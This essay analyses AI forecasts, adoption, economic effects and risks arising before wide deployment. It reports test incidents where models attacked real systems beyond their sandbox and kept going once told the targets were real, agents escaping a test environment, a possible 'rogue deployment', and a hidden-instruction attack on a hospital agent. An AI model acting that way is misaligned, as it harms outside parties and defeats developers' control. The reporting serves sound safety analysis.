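The first two rows differ only in how likely flat productivity would be if models could do the jobs. Much of the disagreement between Patel and the people he accuses of "cope" is about that probability. Patel thinks firms would hire a capable model almost at once, so he should find flat productivity surprising if such a model existed. Someone who thinks firms need years to reorganise should find it unsurprising.

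Matthew Barnett gives a real estimate of something similar in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. He was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that AI with the necessary abilities would make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent is close to the 0.20 in the ten-year row, although he was talking about much faster growth.

The ten years should be counted from when models can first do most office jobs, not from ChatGPT's release. Models from 2023 clearly couldn't do those jobs, so flat productivity that year isn't evidence about the models of 2026. Each new quarter of flat figures isn't fresh evidence either, because the same slow firms could be responsible every time.

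Direct tests are more informative than productivity figures. Suppose the poor results on freelance projects had a probability of 0.90 if models couldn't do most office jobs and 0.30 if they could, allowing for the test's unusual amount of visual work. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability that models can't do most office jobs at 75 per cent. A sceptic arguing that models lack broad abilities should therefore cite the freelance test before the productivity figures.

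Productivity figures provide almost no evidence about whether models have an ability such as finding severe software flaws. A few people could use a model to find such flaws without changing how anyone else works, so flat productivity is about equally likely whether or not the model can do it. Waiting longer doesn't help much. Suppose the probability of flat productivity after ten years were 0.90 if models lacked the ability and 0.89 if they had it. Seeing flat productivity for those ten years would then raise the chance that models lacked the ability from 50 per cent to only 50.3 per cent.

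## Which have forecasters misjudged more: capability, adoption or economic impact?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated capability, in one case by decades, but they have also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* used scored forecasts to test Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict, and found that revenue didn't fit it. Hardly any forecasts of economic impact have reached their target dates, though people who expected little effect by 2026 have been right so far.

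### Test scores and revenue in 2025

The most useful comparison comes from a survey in which the same people forecast AI test scores and revenue for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). The 421 respondents were mostly junior people with some experience in AI. As a group they were not sceptical about AI progress, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

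The last column of the table shows the actual rise as a percentage of the rise the median respondent expected. A figure above 100 per cent means that the median respondent underestimated the rise.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
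| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

AI companies' revenue should count as a measure of adoption rather than economic impact, because it is what people and firms pay to use AI. If a law firm pays OpenAI $1 million to use its models and gains nothing from them, OpenAI's revenue rises but the law firm produces no more than before.

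Some of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey's starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue.

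Revenue also has no ceiling, whereas a forecast score of 88 per cent can be at most 12 points too low. It may be fairer to compare how early each outcome arrived. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion, it passed the forecast of $16 billion around the end of July 2025, five months early. If the Cybench score also rose steadily, it passed its forecast at about the same time. On this measure, the revenue forecast was no worse than the worst capability forecast, though the other capability forecasts were better.

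Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same kind of error. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which is the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Events with a 30 per cent probability happen often enough that this forecast alone isn't a serious miss. A model could earn the high rating by inventing a truly new threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many had argued that the first was unlikely, and respondents didn't expect the second either. The median respondent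 also thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would probably rise from low to medium, and both did.

### Bigger errors over longer periods

Forecasts made several years ahead have done worse on capability. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects it covered and others "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

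| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These questions resemble questions about adoption because they depend on how much equipment industry builds. The errors show that people can overestimate how fast a technology will spread,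 although AI's users need much less new equipment.

We shouldn't count the four AI results as separate mistakes, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who underestimated those advances would have done badly on all four questions. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved so far. The questions closest to economic impact come due in 2030. They cover labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services.

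The largest known error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Quanta Magazine reported that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who had publicly argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at only 7 per cent.

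### A panel that covers all three

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. Its 339 experts forecast alongside superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The survey covers capability, adoption and the economy, so it should eventually give the best comparison.

The panel has been too cautious about capability. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This miss of about five years overstates the error, because the set had only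 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them.

The panel also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

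The errors on adoption were smaller. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Their revenue had reached $100 billion by July. In the panel's first surveys, experts expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours by 2030, roughly triple the share at the end of 2025.

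Most forecasters didn't expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. They deserve some credit, but the forecast was easy, because a large economy usually doesn't change much in a year or two. Even in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change when the Institute scored all the resolved questions together.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how often people expect too little. If revenue reaches $100 billion in July, we can already say that a forecast of $90 billion by December was too low, but we have to wait until December to say that a forecast of $225 billion was too high. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies combined, and concedes that it may prove too optimistic. Todd published the article in October, and so could count the forecasts for 2026 that AI had already beaten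 but not all of those it would miss.

People who write forecasting questions also prefer things that are easy to measure. A benchmark gives one agreed number, while different surveys of AI use give very different answers. Easy questions can also stand in for harder ones. RE-Bench is meant to track AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted the RE-Bench score almost perfectly, but that doesn't show they could predict when AI will do research by itself.

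### The launch of ChatGPT

Adoption can jump with only a modest improvement in capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023.

ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had trained the model to hold a conversation, which made it more useful, but developers had been able to pay for similar models for most of 2022. The biggest change was in the product, which let anyone open a web page, type a question and get an answer for free.

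Someone who had correctly predicted every benchmark score of 2022 would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT to reach 100 million users, and anyone who saw only the user numbers might have wrongly inferred a huge leap in capability. The 2025 survey shows a milder mismatch, with most test scores close to the forecasts but revenue nearly twice as high as forecast. Without a dated forecast to score, though, ChatGPT shows only that such a surprise can happen and how, not how often it does.

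### Kokotajlo's two forecasts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI. The technical parts hold up well. For 2022 he described chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and for 2026 he predicted that AI assistants would finally become useful. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with each other. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at a strong human level by November 2022.

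His political forecasts were much less accurate. He expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. People do argue about politics in different places online, but the internet hasn't divided to that extent. Narayanan and Kapoor judged his social predictions to be wrong overall, even in direction. They also note in AI as Normal Technology that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't happened.

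But their verdict is too sweeping if "social" includes business. Kokotajlo imagined investors putting a lot of money into start-ups built on language models in 2023, while most of the resulting apps didn't work yet, which describes that year well. He gave few numbers for the social effects, so how harshly we judge his social predictions depends partly on which passages we pick.

His later record doesn't seem to fit a pattern of being good at technology and bad at everything else. Overall, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, but its revenue forecast was much too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. In the survey for 2025, Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that he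 and two colleagues did particularly well on public concern, which rose less than most respondents expected.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The same capability forecast can be consistent with any growth forecast in that range, because forecasters disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

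In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the question of what AI will be able to do from the question of how it will affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "moderate" one, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. They told respondents to judge what AI could do, even if regulation or other obstacles delayed its use.

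On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47.4 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent, or 61.4 per cent in total. But their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5 per cent a year for 2025–29, barely above the 2.4 per cent of the previous five years. That was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, so the economists probably expected some benefit from AI. Their most common reason for not expecting more was that technologies take a long time to spread.

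Even a large capability surprise wouldn't change these forecasts much. When the economists assumed the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2025–29 rose only to 3.3 per cent. For the late 2040s it rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was instead about the economic effects of very capable AI.

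Some people at AI companies expect far more. Amodei has talked about growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 per cent a year. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow.

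These views may not be typical of the industry. The AI company staff in Karger and colleagues' survey also gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent. But only 27 of them were in the final sample, and the survey took about eight hours, so people who expected the economy to double every year may have been less willing to take part.

None of these growth forecasts can be properly scored yet:

| Forecast | When we can score it |
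|---|---|
| Economists: 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | After the end of 2030, if judges can agree which scenario fits best |
| Economists and AI company staff: growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–29 | 2030 |
| Amodei: AI could push growth to 10–15% a year | Slow growth can't prove it wrong, because it says only what could happen |
| Douglas: economic doublings in the 2030s | The end of the 2030s, or sooner if the economy doubles |
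| Moll and Imas: a bet that growth in American GDP per person stays below 15% in every year through 2033 | 2034, or sooner if they lose |

Even in 2030, growth of exactly 2.5 per cent wouldn't show that the economists had been right about AI. AI's benefit could be large but cancelled out by ageing or a trade war, or it could be small, with growth coming from something else. The bet is a clearer test, but its threshold is so high that Moll and Imas would win even if growth reached 12 per cent a year, although they had called growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely.

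## Can AI be dangerous before it is widely adopted?

AI can cause some kinds of harm before it is widely adopted. It can't put millions of people out of work until thousands of employers use it, but one criminal with a good enough model could attack a hospital even if no companies in the country used AI. The table sorts some commonly discussed harms by how much adoption they require.

| Harm | Who has to be using AI | Does slow adoption delay it? |
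|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Many employers | Yes |
| Gradual dependence, in which people lose the ability to manage without AI | Most people or institutions | Yes |
| Mass persuasion by chatbots | Millions of people | Yes, though a propagandist could also use AI to write posts for people who never use it themselves |
| Cyberattack | One attacker | Hardly |
| Help with a biological weapon | One user, who also needs materials and skill | Hardly |
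| A model acting against its developer's wishes | One laboratory | No |

The number of users still matters when one is enough, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody dangerous. If each of N users has a probability p of misusing a model, then

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in a million. With 1,000 users the chance is 0.1 per cent, and with a million users it is 63 per cent. A developer can therefore lower the risk a lot by offering a model only to a few trusted customers. Slow adoption by firms doesn't give the same protection, because a criminal can open an account before most firms have started using the model. The formula probably understates the risk, since people who want to do harm will seek out a model that can help them.

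### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree that AI can be dangerous before it is widely adopted. "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", they write in AI as Normal Technology. They conclude that we should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and concentrate on deployment, where individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene.

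They would say the same if AI began to improve itself. In their view, many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a model invents a drug, for example, somebody still has to run a clinical trial.

They argue that people can keep AI under control without alignment, which means without first making sure that it has the right goals. This doesn't seem particularly hard to them, and they think it needs no scientific breakthrough. Their case for safety doesn't depend on AI being adopted slowly.

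They say their economic and safety arguments "don't overlap much", so someone might agree that law firms will take 20 years to reorganise around AI and still think that a powerful model would be very hard to control. Flat productivity at law firms over those 20 years wouldn't be evidence for or against that view about control.

Their claim about deployment also depends on what counts as deployment. If it means releasing a model to customers, then a model that does damage during a test is a counterexample. If it means any use at all, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a model that nobody runs can't hurt anyone. But the broader meaning is much less reassuring, because it includes a developer's internal use of its own models, which can start the day training ends.

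### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project accepts that many organisations will resist AI for as long as they can, but thinks a few adopters matter far more than the rest: AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military.

This argument starts with AI companies because they face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. Regulators mostly leave them alone, and their employees are very good at using AI. The AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to do AI research, which would produce better AI for further research, until capabilities become extreme. These systems could then help remove the remaining barriers to adoption, for example by persuading officials to relax regulations.

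For government, the project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For the military, it cites $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These came before late 2026, when *AI 2027* had forecast such contracts.

This evidence is thin. The survey measured how often officials used AI, not whether they let it influence important decisions. A contract shows that the military plans to use AI for something, and the project admits it doesn't know the details. The evidence about AI companies has become much stronger since the project wrote its reply.

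### Use inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running, so for every 100 people at work, agents ran for about 2,500 hours a day. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. National averages are a poor guide to how heavily the most enthusiastic organisations use AI.

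Running time and token counts measure usage rather than results, and OpenAI's figures on success are more modest. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks and researchers have limited computing power for experiments.

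OpenAI's November update showed that the agents' performance was still uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure in September, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If researchers started asking Claude to run hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude's share would rise even if important discoveries took as long as before. Deciding who "leads" a piece of work also takes judgement, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

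### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this use speeds up progress comes from an outside group, METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

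The public evidence for this is mostly an index that combines the models' benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the index had grown before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
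| Range across other ways of doing the calculation | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

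METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, isn't the explanation. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

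Readers have to take part of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

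The acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. If he is right, some of the most important progress of 2026 took place in models that had no customers.

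### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both its training compute and how efficiently its developer uses that compute. Researchers improve only the efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

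Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of efficiency improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers at perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

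The close match is less impressive than it looks because programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial had already shown. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. Under Cotra's formula, making efficiency improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour. If labour accounted for 70 per cent of the result instead of half, it would take only 3.7 times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain.

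Even a tenfold speed-up at one AI developer would barely affect the national economy. Suppose the developer employs 5,000 people of average productivity in a country with 160 million workers. If AI made all 5,000 ten times as productive, the country's labour productivity would rise by less than 0.03 per cent.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Faster research isn't harmful in itself, but the worry is that research that runs twice as fast leaves half as much time to prepare for each new capability.

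### Does a laboratory need feedback from real use?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that a developer can't get very far by itself. They think AI improves through a loop in which people use a product, the developer learns from what goes wrong, and the improved product can then be used in harder situations. Slow adoption would therefore also slow gains in capability. Self-driving cars took two decades to go through this process because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and society limits how many of those AI developers can run.

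The AI Futures Project replies that this argument assumes AI will always need far more experience than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. If AI became as good at learning from limited data, it wouldn't need decades of driving. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, so developers have plenty of real use to learn from.

The reply about driving shows that rapid learning is possible, but not that AI developers are about to achieve it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's measurements mostly cover tidy tasks, where real-world feedback matters least.

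How much the objection reassures us should depend on the capability. A model can practise hacking in a laboratory, without customers, because a developer can build a practice network, let the model attack it and check automatically whether it got in. Biology is slower, since somebody has to grow the cells and wait. Running a company or persuading a parliament would be harder still to practise in private. The need for feedback from real use may therefore seriously limit AI that can do everything, but do little to hold back AI that is dangerous in one way.

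### Models that broke into real systems during tests

By September 2026, AI models had harmed outsiders before reaching the public. Anthropic described four such incidents that month in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, all in cybersecurity tests of the kind that it regularly runs before releasing a model. The test instructions told Claude to break into a fictional target and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

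In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and deleted some of its records. The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally, which stopped its attack once it worked out that the systems were real. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

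The four incidents came from seven runs, each with a single copy of a model working for 10 to 34 hours. The runs total at most about 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person, which would be a tiny amount of use even for a small company.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later revised this view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and had been reckless in pursuing it.

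But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. People had told the models to carry out a cyberattack and had removed the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

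These cases count against the narrow version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in which risks arise only once a model reaches customers. They give more support to the argument about control. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which requires no scientific breakthrough. But two of the leading developers still failed to contain their models, so knowing how to control a system provides little reassurance if the people responsible make mistakes.

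A worse case would be a model that kept itself running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Such a deployment would not need any customers. "Minimal" and "plausibly" are important qualifications, though, and having the ability and motive to start a rogue deployment is different from starting one.

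### The PHP flaws

A few people outside the AI companies can also have a large effect. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical security flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

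The researchers reported the flaws so the maintainers could fix them, but word leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days of the fixes coming out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

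Only the researchers needed to use AI for this to happen. PHP had spread across the web over three decades, so a flaw in it put websites at risk even if their owners had never used a chatbot. A cyberattack that relies on AI can therefore be dangerous before AI is widely adopted, as long as the vulnerable software is widespread.

Slow adoption can even increase the danger. One team can find a software flaw, but the people who run millions of websites all have to install an update to fix it. If attackers adopt AI faster than defenders, the attackers' advantage grows.

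The case mainly shows that the work of a few people can have wide effects. It is weaker evidence about how much the models contributed, because people found serious flaws in widely used software long before AI could help. One example is Heartbleed, found in 2014, which exposed passwords and other private data on a large share of secure websites. The PHP flaws also did not lead to a known disaster.

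### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best example of a harm that a few AI users could cause, though doing so may still be difficult. Making one requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot can supply only advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested how much that advice helps. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet-only group, but the difference was not significant.

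This is better evidence than a written test because it measured what people physically did. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many limits on AI lie outside the model. For example, someone might contaminate a sample even after a chatbot has described the procedure perfectly.

But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a large effect. With a 7 per cent success rate in one group, the other would have needed roughly 17 per cent for the difference to be statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 times (a substantial benefit).

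The models have also improved since. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known kinds of weapon. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

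These assessments are consistent with the trial. Anthropic was deciding which precautions to take with much newer models, and a developer can reasonably take precautions before anyone has shown that a novice would succeed. Repeating the trial with current models would give a clearer answer for novices, but it wouldn't settle how much AI could help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill the novices lacked.

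## Does slow adoption make dangerous capabilities easier or harder to notice?

Slow adoption can make a dangerous capability easier to notice, because testers have more time before AI reaches places where it could do damage. It can also make one harder to notice, because fewer people use the model and might stumble on what it can do. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the capability shows up in ordinary use or only when an expert looks for it.

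### More time for testers

Slow adoption keeps AI with weak safeguards out of critical systems, so people can find many of the faults while AI is still doing low-stakes work such as drafting emails. If a hospital takes five years to let AI agents edit patients' records, testers have five years to discover that an agent will delete a record if somebody hides an instruction in a scanned letter. A hospital that connected its agents in the first month might have discovered this only after losing records.

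Developers sometimes slow adoption on purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. The restricted release gave them a chance to fix security holes before attackers had an equally capable model.

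Slow adoption gives testers less time than it might seem, because new models come out before slow customers adopt the old ones. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so each of the first two was the newest version for 12 weeks at most. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI will be using a later model than the one testers examined in the first year. Much of what they learned probably applies to later versions, but the new abilities most need testing.

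### Fewer people looking

Most people know AI from the products they use, which may not be the best ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people might expect. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that voice mode would fumble very simple questions while OpenAI's best coding agent could work coherently for an hour. Someone who had tried only voice mode would have had little reason to worry about AI's ability to attack software.

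In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls the change "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to ever again need him to prove a theorem. Few people outside his field would have noticed a change like that in their own work.

Steady economic figures could make dangerous capabilities harder to notice. A finance minister who sees productivity growing at its usual rate might treat AI as a low priority and give less money to the people who test it. This is plausible, but it's hard to show that it has happened. American productivity growth was about average in autumn 2026, and US security agencies still called for a faster change of encryption after AI companies told them about weaknesses. Officials' attention may depend more on whether somebody brings them specific evidence than on economic figures.

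Wide use reveals broad improvements. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noticed a "step change" through ordinary work, when Fable 5 began to find real problems in his drafts. He had not thought earlier models worth asking. A jump like that is a good reason to test a model for specific dangers, but editing drafts can't show whether the model could help someone make a virus.

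### The chance of noticing

Suppose an ability shows in a fraction p of uses, and whoever is looking recognises it with probability q. A single use then reveals it with probability pq, and over n uses

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − pq)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−npq)

Suppose an ability appears in 1 in 100,000 uses. If testers run 10,000 tests and inspect each one closely enough to always recognise the ability, q is 1 and npq is 0.1, so they have a 9.5 per cent chance of noticing it. Users have the same chance over a million ordinary uses if they recognise the ability 1 per cent of the time it appears. A rate that low is realistic for many abilities. For example, someone who asks for help with a broken website, and gets a fix that exploits an unknown security flaw, may notice only that the website works.

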